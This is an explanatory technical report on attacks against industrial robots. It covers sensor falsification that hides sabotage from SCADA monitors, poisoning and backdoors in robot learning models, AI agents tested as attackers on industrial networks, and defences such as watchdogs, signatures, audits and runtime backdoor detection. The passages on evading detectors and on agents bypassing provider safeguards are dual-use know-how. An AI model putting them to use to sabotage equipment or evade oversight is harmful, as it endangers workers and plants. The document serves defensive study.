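Suppose a robot arm is programmed to turn a joint to 40 degrees. The controller, the computer that runs the arm, sends current to the joint's motor. A sensor measures the joint's angle, and the controller adjusts the current until the measured angle matches the target. Engineers call this a closed loop. The controller also sends the angle to the plant's supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which displays and stores data from many machines.

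An attacker can change the command so that the joint stops at 41 degrees instead of 40, but the SCADA screen then shows 41. To hide the error, the attacker must also subtract one degree from the reported angle.

| What the attacker changes | Where the joint stops | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40° | 40° |
| The command | 41° | 41° |
| The report | 40° | 39° |
| Both | 41° | 40° |

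If r is the intended angle and b is the attacker's change, the screen shows

$$(r+b)-b = r$$

Software that compares the reported angle with the intended one finds no difference, however large b is, so a stricter alarm limit doesn't help.

Falsifying the sensor reading before it reaches the controller both moves the joint to the wrong angle and hides the error from the operator. If the target is 40 degrees and the reading is one degree too low, the controller stops the joint when the reading is 40, although the true angle is 41, and the screen shows 40.

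Small errors in a joint's angle matter because the arm magnifies them. With the tool 800 mm from the joint, an error of one degree moves the tool by about 14 mm (800 × π/180). An error of 0.1 degrees moves it by about 1.4 mm, which could misplace a weld but would probably not be noticed by a person outside the fence.

### The 2017 tests on an ABB robot

Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro attacked a real industrial robot in 2017. *Rogue Robots*, by Maggi, Quarta and colleagues, describes five kinds of attack.

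| What the attacker alters | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Settings of the control loop | Slow, inaccurate or unstable movement |
| Calibration of the joint sensors | Erratic movement that can damage the robot |
| The robot's program | Small flaws in the product |
| The status shown to the operator | Someone enters the cell while the motors are on |
| The robot's actual state | The arm moves at full speed near a person |

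The first kind leaves the program alone, so an engineer who read it line by line would find no mistake. A simplified loop shows how much the settings matter. Suppose that in each cycle the controller corrects a fraction k of the remaining error e:

$$e_{\text{next}} = (1-k)\,e$$

If the joint starts one degree from its target and k is 0.5, the error after ten cycles is about 0.001 degrees. With k at 0.1, the joint is still 0.35 degrees short. With k at 1.9, the error is also 0.35 degrees, but the joint overshoots the target every cycle. With k at 2.1, the overshoots grow and the error reaches 2.6 degrees. Real controllers have more settings, but Maggi and colleagues describe the same range of effects, from slow movement that spoils a weld to overshoots that can break the robot.

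Other settings describe the weight and shape of the arm and the part it carries. The controller uses them to calculate how much force to apply, so false values can make the arm push too hard. This is especially dangerous with cobots, which must stay within force and pressure limits for each part of the human body.

The effect of the second kind of attack depends on when the calibration changes. If it changes while the robot is still, the next movement can be erratic because the controller corrects for the wrong sensor error. If it changes during a movement, a controller that supervises speed and position can detect the problem and stop the robot. An attacker could repeat the change to keep triggering this safety function and halt production.

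The test robot was a six-jointed ABB IRB140, a caged arm that can carry 6 kg. Maggi and colleagues report demonstrating how a remote attacker could introduce small defects into a product, damage the robot, steal trade secrets or injure people. They tested only one model but argue that it represents a large class because industrial robots follow common standards. Their controller ran an older version of ABB's software, but they confirmed with ABB that the findings also applied to the then-current version.

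ABB disputed the danger to people, replying that the operating mode on the operator's handheld screen is for information only and isn't part of the safety system. In a properly guarded cell, anyone who enters while the robot is in automatic mode triggers a protective stop, whatever the screen shows. Maggi and colleagues answered that, according to a survey of robot users, not every installation follows the rules. They had carried out the fourth and fifth kinds of attack on an installation that didn't follow them.

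Both accounts can be true. A false status display endangers people only if the robot has no other safeguard to stop it, such as a gate switch that works independently of the screen. A gate switch doesn't protect the product, however, because it doesn't react to a misplaced weld.

The researchers also used public internet search services to estimate how many robots outsiders might reach. In March 2017 they found 28 robots and 83,673 industrial routers, which connect machines to outside networks. About 5,100 of the routers required no login. These figures don't measure how many robots were at risk, since a router may connect other equipment or none. The figures are also more than nine years old.

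### Seven robots that appeared to work normally

In *CORMAND2*, Pu, He and colleagues (2024) analysed more than three million messages sent over the networks of laboratory robots and found weaknesses that could let an attacker read, alter or block the data. They then built an automated attack that changes a robot's movements while sending the SCADA system false data that shows normal operation.

The team tested the attack on seven robots from six manufacturers, including two ABB IRB120 arms, and confirmed that it could degrade manufacturing. The range of manufacturers makes it unlikely that the weakness is one company's design mistake. But seven laboratory robots are not a representative sample of factory robots, whose networks and safety equipment vary.

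The damage from such an attack depends on the product's tolerance, the largest error an acceptable part can have. Suppose a robot drills holes whose positions must be within 0.3 mm of the target. If its ordinary errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, it misplaces about 0.3% of the holes. An attacker who shifts every hole by 0.2 mm raises that share to about 16%. If the tool is 800 mm from the joint, changing the joint angle by only about 0.014 degrees produces this shift. The same shift would make no practical difference when a robot stacks boxes.

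The finished parts would still reveal the problem, because falsifying the robot's data doesn't change where the holes are. An inspector with a gauge would find 16 bad parts in 100 instead of fewer than one. But the robot's records would show accurate movements, so the staff might suspect a worn drill or a loose fixture and replace the wrong component. If the attacker sabotaged only one part in 50, the share of bad parts would rise from about 0.3% to 0.6%, which could pass for ordinary variation.

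### Detecting an intruder from the robot's behaviour

Anomaly detectors can also monitor a robot's joint angles, speeds and timings. Robots repeat the same movements thousands of times, so even a small change is noticeable. Narayanan and Bobba used machine learning to detect anomalies in industrial arms in a 2018 paper that Pu and colleagues cite.

Pu and colleagues point out that existing detectors assume the movement data reaching the SCADA system is authentic. If an attacker replaces that data with readings that match normal operation, then

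$$P(\text{alarm during attack}) = P(\text{alarm during normal operation})$$

A detector that raises one false alarm in 1,000 normal cycles would therefore raise about one alarm in 1,000 sabotaged cycles. A detector that finds 99% of genuine collisions and jams would detect no more of the sabotage than one that finds half of them, as long as both examine only the falsified data.

A robot's power consumption provides separate evidence of how it moved. Pu, He and several co-authors had earlier proposed using it as a fingerprint to detect replay attacks, in which an attacker sends old readings in place of current ones. A motor draws more power when it lifts a heavy part or accelerates quickly. If the reported movement is slow but the power consumption suggests a fast one, at least one of the two is wrong. The check needs a meter that the attacker can't also falsify. It works better for large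 changes than for small ones, because an arm that stops 0.014 degrees too far would use almost the same power as one that stops in the right place.

Another technique, called watermarking, adds small random changes to the commands and checks that the same changes appear in the joint readings. An old recording contains different changes, so a replay fails the check. Watermarking works less well against an attacker who alters current readings. If r is the original command, w the random change and b the attacker's offset, the joint goes to r + w + b. The attacker then subtracts b from the reading, leaving r + w, which passes the check. The random changes must also be small enough not to spoil the product.

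Comparing the finished parts or the tool's position with the reported movement avoids this problem, provided that the measurement comes from an independent sensor.

### Falsified logs as training data

An attack can still do harm after it ends, because factories store robot data and later use it for training. Falsified logs then contaminate the training data, even if the attacker did not intend to affect any model.

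Suppose a plant trains a model to predict bad parts from the robot's movements, using records of 1,000 drilled parts, 100 of them made during undetected sabotage. If holes are misplaced in 0.3% of the normal parts and 16% of the sabotaged ones, about 19 parts are bad, and the recorded movement looks perfect for about 16 of them. A model trained on these records would learn that accurate movement is little protection against bad parts. If the plant had also used a new supplier's metal during the sabotage, the model could learn a shortcut and predict bad parts from the metal.

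A robot that learns from demonstrations could be affected more directly. If an attacker shifts the joint readings in every recording but leaves the images unchanged, the robot learns to match each image to the wrong arm position. False joint offsets badly affected the Maniformer team's robot when they were in every recording, but not when a quarter of the recordings were correct. An attack throughout a recording campaign could therefore ruin the whole dataset, while a short attack on a large archive might do little harm.

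An anomaly detector trained on recordings of a visible attack can learn to accept attacks, as happened with the water-plant records, but falsified logs that look normal mostly give it more examples of normal operation. The harm comes later, when engineers search the archive for examples of sabotage to test the detector and find none. A detector can get an excellent score on such an archive because the archive contains no visible attacks.

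The falsified records in these logs are the ones that look right, so an investigator who discovers the intrusion can't repair the logs just by deleting unusual records. Unless another system recorded the true movements, the safest choice is to discard everything from the affected period, including any genuine records.

### Stuxnet and the record of attacks

The best-known precedent for hiding sabotage this way is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that attacked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It used false data injection, not data poisoning, replaying readings recorded during normal operation while it changed the centrifuges' speed. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stuxnet destroyed equipment while operators received false sensor data.

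Replayed readings don't reflect new changes to a machine, so an operator who slows it and sees no change in the displayed speed has a reason to investigate. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an analysis from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raises the possibility that attackers could instead use a learned model to generate false sensor readings. Such a model could produce a plausible response to the operator's command. Kravchik and colleagues already used a model in their attacks on a simulated chemical plant to predict how the plant would react.

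*Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an August 2026 advisory from the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other agencies about real attacks on programmable logic controllers (PLCs). These are small industrial computers that switch motors, valves and other equipment on and off. A PLC often coordinates a robot with the conveyors and clamps around it, so false commands from one could disrupt a cell even if nobody had tampered with the robot's own controller.

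According to CIO Influence's *Dragos OT Cybersecurity Report*, an announcement of the security company Dragos's annual review for 2026, attackers are mapping control loops in industrial plants. An intruder needs this knowledge to falsify readings convincingly, because changing one value usually means changing others that depend on it. Dragos also reports a 49% increase in ransomware groups able to reach operational technology, the computers and networks that control machinery. The figure doesn't measure how many factories were harmed. Victims notice ransomware quickly because it usually makes data or computers unavailable until they pay, but successful falsification may never be noticed or counted.

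Incident databases also contain events that weren't attacks, so counting every entry as an attack on a factory would give the wrong total. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Forescout accidentally destroyed hardware while using Anthropic's AI model Claude to adapt an existing attack from one WAGO PLC to another. The damage occurred during a security test and involved no poisoned training data.

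Investigators could work out what Stuxnet was designed to do by examining its code, but a false demonstration or a shrunken defect box is an ordinary data file with no malicious code to examine. To make a strong case that someone had poisoned a factory's training data, investigators would need an earlier copy of the dataset to find what had changed, access logs to find who changed it, and a model retrained without the suspect records to test whether they caused the failure. A factory that had overwritten the old data might be able to show that its model was bad but not that anyone had sabotaged it.

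### AI agents as attackers

Attacking a factory has traditionally required knowledge of both computer networks and industrial machinery. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI agents tested by the American consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory, using machinery they hadn't encountered before. They changed their approach when something blocked them and moved physical equipment within minutes.

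*AIエージェント、工場の制御システムへ約16分で到達* (三村, 2026), a Japanese article, reports tests in which AI agents reached an industrial control network just over 16 minutes after a breach of the outer network. The agents also operated a robot arm. The article lists authenticated SCADA connections, which other equipment already accepts, among the dangers. A command sent through such a connection can look the same as an operator's, so a robot would have no basis for rejecting it.

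Moving a robot arm is easier than sabotaging its work unnoticed. An agent attempting what CORMAND2 does would also have to choose a change small enough to escape attention but large enough to spoil the part, and keep the reported data consistent with it. The eight scenarios show that agents can get far enough to attempt such sabotage, but not how often they would succeed in a working factory, where staff might notice the intrusion and disconnect the network.

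Forescout's experiment went less smoothly. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* that adapting the attack took hours and ended with a PLC that no longer worked. The researchers also had to give the AI considerable guidance. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Forescout was modifying an attack for a particular device while Booz Allen's agents were moving through a network. But accidentally disabling a machine would defeat an attack meant to keep it running while falsifying its data, though it may not matter to an attacker who only wants to stop production.

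CSET expected that using machine learning to model industrial processes would help advanced attackers fail less often, but would not improve the operations of less skilled ones. These tests cast some doubt on the second prediction, because AI agents that can find their way around unfamiliar equipment could help less skilled attackers. However, the Forescout researchers still needed their own expertise.

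A separate Booz Allen test series, the Cyber Weapon Index, tests AI models on attacking ordinary computer networks, which an intruder may have to cross before reaching a factory's machines. Each model controls an attacking computer without step-by-step help, and the testers check its results against network traffic and security logs rather than trusting the model's own account. In the October 2026 edition, Claude Opus 5 gained full administrative control of the test network in every attempt. The index doesn't test whether a model can operate machinery.

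Model developers can block some of this use. Booz Allen found that every leading American provider it tested restricted attacks, by having the model refuse, screening requests or requiring special authorisation. These controls don't apply to a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that users can run this way, scored 70 for carrying out attacks. The best American model scored 86 and the previous best Chinese one scored 47. So a factory can't rely on AI providers to stop an intruder's agent and has to detect false commands and readings itself.

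## Missing and delayed data

Data can also go missing or arrive late without an intruder, for example when a camera cable works loose, a network drops messages or a computer falls behind. A robot can then act on a scene that no longer exists. Gaps in stored records can mislead people who later study them and skew models trained on them, even if the robot worked normally at the time.

### Losing a camera during a task

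*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) describes tests of six robot models, including π0 and π0.5, on 40 simulated tasks. Each model used one external camera and one on the robot's wrist. With both cameras working, the models succeeded in 92.5% to 98.8% of trials. Average success fell to 10–29% when one view was missing, and to 17–35% when one camera's images were out of date. The drop is partly due to dataset bias, because the models had learned from demonstrations in which both cameras worked.

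The researchers then tested two of the models on a real Franka arm, with ten trials for each condition. They either replaced the external camera's image with a black frame or delayed it by one planning cycle. The wrist camera kept working normally.

| Task | Model | Normal | External camera black | External camera late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick and place | LaWAM | 80% | 0% | 30% |
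| Move a box | π0.5 | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Move a box | LaWAM | 80% | 0% | 40% |

π0.5 could still move a box when its images arrived late, perhaps because this takes fewer steps than picking something up and placing it.

The effect also depends on which camera fails. *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in 900 simulated kitchen scenes where cameras were switched off partway through tasks. The results count only scenes that the model could complete with every camera working. When the wrist camera failed 30% of the way through a pick-and-place task, π0.5 completed 5.9% of these scenes on average. When both external cameras failed instead, it completed 23.9%.

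Jiang and colleagues then trained the models on examples with missing views and used software to predict what a lost camera would have shown. The software withdraws its predictions if they stop agreeing with the remaining evidence, such as images from a working camera. This raised π0.5's success rate from 23.9% to 57.4% when the external cameras were lost, but did not help when the wrist camera was lost. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 improved in both cases. A predicted image may help a robot finish a task, but it can't show a person who entered the cell after the camera failed.

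Even brief losses of data can be harmful. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested a real two-armed robot on six tasks, such as folding a towel and pulling out a plug. Each time the robot planned a chunk of movements, there was a 10% chance that it received no camera images. A model with ordinary training succeeded in 14 of 30 trials with normal vision but only 2 of 30 with these interruptions. The researchers saw the arms jump abruptly during the interrupted trials. If a task takes 20 chunks, about 88% of trials will include at least one blind chunk (1 − 0.9²⁰), and one may be enough to make the robot drop an object.

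One way to reduce a robot model's dependence on vision is to remove whichever kind of input it relies on most from some of the training examples. A model trained this way succeeded in 15 of 30 trials with normal vision and 15 of 30 with interrupted vision. However, it failed to close a zipper in all five trials with normal vision, while the ordinary model succeeded three times. With so few trials per task, it is hard to tell whether the training caused this difference.

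### Acting on an old image

Some delay is normal. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 40 milliseconds between an event and the robot's response: 30 for the image to reach the computer, 5 for processing and 5 for the model's calculation. When the researchers slowed the calculation to 60 milliseconds, the robot's movements became jittery and its performance fell substantially.

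Delay matters most when something in the scene is moving. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested each combination of task, speed and delay in 200 simulated trials. When π0.5 had to put a bowl on a plate moving at 0.1 metres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut its success rate from 71.5% to 40.5%. When the plate was almost still, even a 200-millisecond delay changed the success rate by only a few percentage points.

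In this test the robot stood still while the model calculated. Meanwhile, the plate moved away from where the image showed it, and the pauses made it harder for the arm to keep up.

A robot can avoid the pauses by continuing its old plan while the model prepares a new one, but this can make it fail much more often. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Homeward*, added a 0.25-second delay to simulated tasks in which the camera had moved from its usual position. They tested models that used their software to correct the view. When the robot waited for each new plan, the delay had little effect on success rates, which changed by between -3.7 and +1.2 percentage points. When the robot kept moving and then acted on the old images, success rates fell by 38 to 70 points.

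Wen and colleagues got the opposite result on one task, dropping an object into a moving basket. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, π0.5 succeeded in 48.5% of trials when it paused and 81.5% when it kept moving. The difference probably comes from how the robots used a late plan. Wen and colleagues' robot skipped the opening movements, whose time had already passed, while Lyu and colleagues' robot carried out the whole plan from the start and so repeated movements it had already made. Lyu and colleagues' targets were also mostly stationary, so pausing did little harm. To skip the right number of movements, the software needs the age of the image.

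### Why the last good value can be dangerous

*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) describes repeating the last value as the way most industrial sensor systems handle a missing reading. The error this can introduce depends on how fast the measured quantity changes:

$$\text{largest error} = \text{fastest possible change} \times \text{length of the gap}$$

Repeating the last value during a half-second gap is reasonable for a tank whose level can rise by at most 1 mm per second, because the error is at most 0.5 mm. For a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the error would reach 0.8 metres.

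Suppose the last image before the gap shows a worker 1.2 metres from a robot that must stop when anyone comes within 0.8 metres. After half a second the worker may be 0.4 metres away, but the software still uses the 1.2-metre distance and keeps the robot running. In the 2022 cell that used speed and separation monitoring, a half-second gap would add 1.05 metres to the required distance, because the robot may also be moving towards the worker.

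A robot can usually start again after an unnecessary stop, so software that monitors people should treat missing data as a reason to stop.

### Watchdogs, timestamps and protective stops

A watchdog is a timer that restarts whenever a valid message arrives. If the timer runs out, the system takes a preset action, such as a protective stop, which halts the robot to prevent injury but keeps its place in the program so it can resume.

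OPC Foundation's *Overview of OPC UA Safety* describes a standard way to exchange safety messages between machines over an ordinary network. The receiver starts its timer when it requests data. If the answer is lost or late, the time until the receiver detects the problem is at most

$$T_{\text{detect}} \leq T_{\text{timeout}} + T_{\text{cycle}}$$

where the cycle is the interval between the receiver's checks. With a timeout of 100 milliseconds and a cycle of 10, a person could walk about 0.18 metres before the receiver reacted, instead of 0.8. The robot then still needs time to stop.

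Once the timer runs out, the OPC Foundation requires the receiver to use a substitute value, which is always zero, instead of repeating the last value. Engineers therefore have to define each signal so that zero is safe. For example, 1 has to mean "the area is clear" so that a lost connection stops the robot. If 1 meant "a person is present", the robot would treat a lost connection as an empty area.

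OPC Foundation's *Safety communication layer management* warns that a very short timeout can cause needless stops. If a robot receives 100 messages a second and one in 10,000 arrives too late, it will stop every 100 seconds on average. Staff tired of restarting it may be tempted to lengthen the timeout too much.

Some systems therefore keep moving through very short gaps in data before stopping. Software that controls a Franka arm sends it 1,000 commands a second. According to Franka's *Minimum system and network requirements*, if a movement command is missing, the arm continues at its last acceleration. If a force command is missing, it reuses the last one. It stops if more than 20 commands in a row are missing, which takes about 20 milliseconds, long enough for a person to walk about 3 cm.

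ROS's *Changelog for package ur_client_library* (2026) lists a similar rule for software that controls Universal Robots' arms. In March 2026, developers added an instruction to halt if no new commands arrive.

These checks on commands don't protect against a frozen camera. If a program keeps calculating movements from the same old image, its commands still reach the arm on time and the watchdog never runs out. The program also needs to check the age of each image, which it can calculate from a timestamp:

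$$\text{age} = t_{\text{now}} - t_{\text{captured}}$$

The camera should add the timestamp when it takes the picture, because a timestamp added when the picture reaches the computer leaves out any delay on the way. The camera's and computer's clocks must also agree. If the camera's clock is 0.3 seconds ahead, a picture that is 0.4 seconds old will appear to be 0.1 seconds old. OPC UA Safety avoids this problem by timing the whole exchange with the receiver's clock. Each request also carries a new number, so the receiver can recognise an old answer that arrives late or twice.

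When a connection keeps failing and recovering, the system also needs to wait until it is stable before using its data again. WinCC OA's *Watchdog Groups* describes how this industrial monitoring software marks data as invalid when no value arrives for three times the expected interval. The software marks the data as valid again only after values have arrived without interruption for a set period. Without this delay, a loose cable could make a robot start and stop repeatedly.

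Watchdogs and timestamps do not reveal a sensor that is stuck at one value, because the sensor keeps sending new messages with correct times. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) points out that a stuck sensor's readings also look plausible, so the system needs a separate fault detector.

### Records that vanish because of the failure

Gaps in stored data do the least damage when they have nothing to do with what was happening. Statisticians distinguish three cases, which *Imputation for prediction* (2024) summarises:

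- Data is missing completely at random if every record is equally likely to be lost, as when a faulty network drops one message in 50.
- Data is missing at random if the chance of loss depends only on information that the plant still has. For example, old machines may lose more records than new ones, but engineers know each machine's age and can correct for it.
- Data is missing not at random if the chance of loss depends on the missing value itself, as when a temperature sensor cuts out because it is too hot.

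A machine that stops logging when it fails belongs to the last group. Suppose 20 of 1,000 production runs end in failure and 15 of those 20 records vanish. The archive then contains 985 runs with 5 failures, so the apparent failure rate is about 0.5% instead of 2%. If f is the true failure rate and d is the share of failure records that vanish, the apparent rate is

$$\frac{f(1-d)}{1-fd} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.25}{1 - 0.02 \times 0.75} \approx 0.005$$

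Losing far more records at random would distort the estimate less. If 750 of the 1,000 records were lost regardless of the outcome, the remaining 250 would contain 5 failures on average, still a failure rate of 2%. The estimate would be less precise, but it wouldn't be consistently too low.

The five failures whose records survived may also be unusual. A worn bearing that fails slowly leaves time to save a record, while a sudden short circuit may cut the power to the logger. A model trained on this archive would learn to predict slow failures but have no examples of sudden ones. A test set from the same archive would not reveal the gap.

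A separate count of runs can reveal missing records. If the machine's controller counted 1,000 starts and the archive contains 985 records, including five failures, 15 records are missing. The true failure rate is then between 0.5%, if none of the missing runs failed, and 2%, if they all did. Repair records could narrow the range. The count doesn't show whether the records were lost by accident or an intruder deleted them.

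Storage limits can also cause data loss during a network outage. Tulip, which makes software for factory workstations, says its system queues events when the network is down. The default limit is 100 events, and the system permanently loses any that arrive after the queue is full. A station that produces one event every three seconds would fill the queue in five minutes. If the same electrical fault disrupted the network and the machines, the archive would show the start of the trouble but not the end.

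### Filling in the gaps

Many models can't accept an empty entry, so engineers fill gaps with estimates, a process called imputation. *Toward accurate RUL and SoH estimation using reinforced graph-based physics-informed neural networks* (2025) tested this on a model that predicts the remaining working life of equipment. The researchers deleted either random readings or all the data from some sensors. They then filled the gaps with zeros, with each sensor's average, or by interpolation, which draws a straight line between the readings before and after a gap.

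Using the average gave the best balance of accuracy and stability, and the predictions remained useful even when whole sensors were missing. The losses were larger on two datasets where the equipment ran under several operating conditions and developed different kinds of fault. This may be because an average doesn't fit any of the conditions. If a sensor normally reads 500 at low power and 600 at high power, an average of 550 is wrong for both.

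*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) reports a similar result for models that estimate one quantity from measurements of others. Replacing a faulty sensor's readings with that sensor's average from the training data hardly changed prediction quality on average. This method assumes that the faulty sensor has already been identified.

Both results are less reassuring when the fault itself causes the gap. Suppose a bearing normally runs at 60°C and its sensor cuts out above 90°C. The last readings are 70, 80 and 89. Filling the gap with the average makes the bearing seem to cool to 60°C, and repeating the last value makes it seem to stop heating up. Interpolation needs a later reading, which may never come and which a live system can't wait for. All three methods hide the overheating that the model should predict.

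*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes tests in which high readings were more likely to go missing. With half of the data missing, the highest values survived about a quarter as often as they would have if the losses had been random. The paper notes that when data is lost this way, the surviving data alone does not determine the true pattern exactly, whichever method fills the gaps.

Engineers commonly add a yes-or-no column that shows which values are filled in, similar to the marker that Takanami and colleagues store with repeated readings. In the bearing example, a sudden stop in the sensor's readings is a sign of overheating that a model can learn to use. But if a technician fits a sensor that works at higher temperatures, the readings no longer disappear, and a model that relied on the gap may miss the next overheating bearing.

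## Detecting bad data and protecting its integrity

A factory can check whether a training file has changed since someone signed it, but this doesn't show that the recording in the file was correct when it was signed. Finding a false recording takes an audit or a statistical test, and both can miss it. Because some bad data will get through, other measures limit its effect on the trained model or the machine that the model controls.

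### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash is a short value that software calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a small change, such as rewriting a defect's size from 10 mm to 8 mm, gives a completely different one. If a steel mill stores a label's hash after two inspectors agree on the label, software can recalculate the hash before training and compare it with the stored one to check whether the label has changed.

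If an intruder could rewrite both the label and the stored hash, the altered label would pass this check. A digital signature prevents that. The inspector's software creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Without the secret key, the intruder can't produce a valid signature for the altered label.

An append-only log records every change and never overwrites an old entry. One way to protect the log is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

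$$h_t = H(h_{t-1},\, d_t)$$

Here d is the change being recorded, H is the hash function and t numbers the entries. Altering or deleting an old entry changes every later hash, so a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere would reveal the tampering.

The NSA and its partners recommend all three measures in their guidance on AI data security. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists owners and operators of critical infrastructure among the intended readers. Whoever changes a dataset should sign the new version. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, engineers should abort the run and audit the whole database.

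Under the same guidance, a permanently resized or cropped image becomes a new entry with a note of the change. Such a note would have given engineers a reason to retest the inspection model that missed 26% of defects after a change in image resizing, although it wouldn't have shown that the model relied on image noise.

None of these measures can show that data was true when someone signed it. Bühler and Schutera's three false episodes would pass every check if the attacker signed them before uploading. In Control Design, Kuckhoff recommends signatures to verify the source of sensor data. Signatures protect readings in transit, but a sensor with a dirty lens would still send bad readings with valid signatures. A biased dataset can also be authentic.

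Provenance is more useful once someone has found a false recording, because the log can show which other recordings came from the same account and which models were trained on them. The NSA also advises buyers to consider requiring formal certification that a supplier's data and models are free from known compromised data. Because this covers only known problems, a supplier who has never looked for false data could honestly provide it.

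### How many recordings an audit must check

Bühler and Schutera's most heavily poisoned dataset contained 323 episodes, three of them false. If an auditor checks 32 at random, about a tenth of the total, the chance of finding at least one false episode is

$$1 - \frac{291 \times 290 \times 289}{323 \times 322 \times 321} \approx 0.27$$

The fraction is the probability that all three false episodes are among the 291 that the auditor doesn't check. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to check 173 episodes, or 54% of the dataset.

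In a large dataset, the share that an auditor must check depends almost entirely on the number of false recordings, k:

$$\text{share to check} \approx 1 - 0.1^{1/k}$$

| False recordings in the dataset | Share to check for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 230 | 1% |

If an attacker needed 230 false episodes among the 22,900 in SmolVLA's training collection, an audit would be easy, because an auditor would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of them by checking about 230 episodes. If ten were enough, the auditor would have to check about 4,700 for the same chance. Bühler and Schutera do not establish how few false episodes an auditor could detect as datasets grow and become more varied.

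The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every false episode. If the auditor has a 50% chance of overlooking each one examined, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 32 falls from 27% to about 14%. Even checking all 323 episodes would leave a 12.5% chance of missing all three false ones.

A simple program could check every recording for obvious signs of tampering, such as an image and a movement command that never change. It could catch the false recordings that Bühler and Schutera made by repeating the first moment of a genuine recording for its full length and setting every movement command to the same joint angles. It would miss a real movement paired with the wrong instruction, so an auditor would still need to check that each movement matches its instruction.

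Sampling by contributor also helps. Checking one episode from each uploaded dataset would expose any upload that was entirely false, however large the collection. An attacker could evade this check by mixing a few false episodes into a large upload of genuine ones.

### Filters for unusual recordings

Some filters detect clumsy or faulty demonstrations. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) describes one that ranks demonstrations by the frequencies in their movements. It identifies inefficient control, which is common among inexperienced operators, and removing the low-ranked demonstrations improved the trained robots' performance. But a filter that detects jerky motion might rate Bühler and Schutera's false episodes as unusually smooth, because the commands in them never change.

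*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) combines an autoencoder with the local outlier factor (LOF), the density-based method that Ozbek and colleagues tested on water-plant records. The filter checks the robot's states and actions separately because control errors can affect one without the other. Separate checks could miss poisoned data if an attacker pairs an ordinary image with an ordinary movement from another task, since only the combination is wrong.

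Local outlier factor (LOF) detection might also miss repeated false data, just as it can miss a group of similar attack records. For example, a 15-second false episode recorded at 30 frames per second could contain 450 identical frames. The NSA recommends running anomaly detection before training but describes filtering out malicious data as "a best-effort endeavor".

### Detecting a backdoor while the robot works

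A backdoor scan examines the model instead of its training data. NIST's 2025 taxonomy includes trigger reconstruction, in which software searches for a pattern that makes a model produce the attacker's chosen output. This is easier for an image classifier, where that output is one fixed class, than for a robot, which may move differently each time the trigger appears.

*TMT* (2026) presents a detector that monitors a robot model's internal signals during operation. To use it, engineers need trusted runs without the trigger, but they don't need to know what the trigger is or have an unpoisoned copy of the model.

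A VLA converts each image and instruction into tokens, which are lists of numbers, and passes them through a series of layers. The detector's first network learns what tokens normally look like as they enter the first layer. During training, it receives tokens mixed with random noise and predicts the difference between the noise and the tokens, much as FLUX-mimic does with movements.

When the robot is working, the network receives the tokens X without added noise. Because the noise in training averaged zero, the best prediction is now −X, and adding the prediction to X should give a result close to zero. The anomaly score is the average squared error:

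$$s(X) = \frac{\lVert X + f(X)\rVert^2}{n}$$

Here f(X) is the prediction and n is the number of values in the tokens. The network also receives the average of the tokens from the previous planning step. If a value is −0.80 and the network predicts −0.79, the squared error is 0.0001. On an unfamiliar input, it might predict −0.50, and the squared error would be 0.09.

A second network learns how tokens normally change between one layer and the next. A large prediction error suggests that the model is processing the input abnormally. The detector monitors only one pair of neighbouring layers. It chooses that pair after the first network flags a suspicious run on a familiar task and the second network's errors confirm the suspicion. The backdoor therefore has to activate at least once before this check is fully set up, and in a factory that first activation might cause an accident.

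Finally, engineers set an alarm threshold for each network using trusted runs kept out of training. For the first network, the threshold is the score that 99% of those runs stay below, plus a margin. An alarm sounds if either network's score exceeds its threshold.

The researchers trained the detector on three of ten simulated tasks and tested it on the other seven. They used three attacks and compared the detector with ten others, including the one from Fu and colleagues.

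| Trigger and effect | Attacks caught, *TMT* | False alarms, *TMT* | Attacks caught, Fu and colleagues | False alarms, Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch makes the task fail | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Box makes the robot pursue the attacker's goal | 83.4% | 8.6% | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| The word "carefully" and a red dot make the gripper open | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The box attack is difficult to detect because each movement can look normal even though the robot is pursuing the wrong goal. Of the other ten detectors, the most sensitive caught 43% of box attacks but also raised alarms in 43% of normal runs. The researchers adapted the rival methods themselves and describe the comparison as post hoc, so an independent test might produce a smaller difference.

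At a false alarm rate of 8.6%, a robot would stop about 86 times in 1,000 cycles. The detector could do better in a factory cell with a fixed set of tasks, because it could be trained on all of them. When trained this way in a test, it caught 95.4% of the box attacks and raised false alarms in 0.6% of normal runs.

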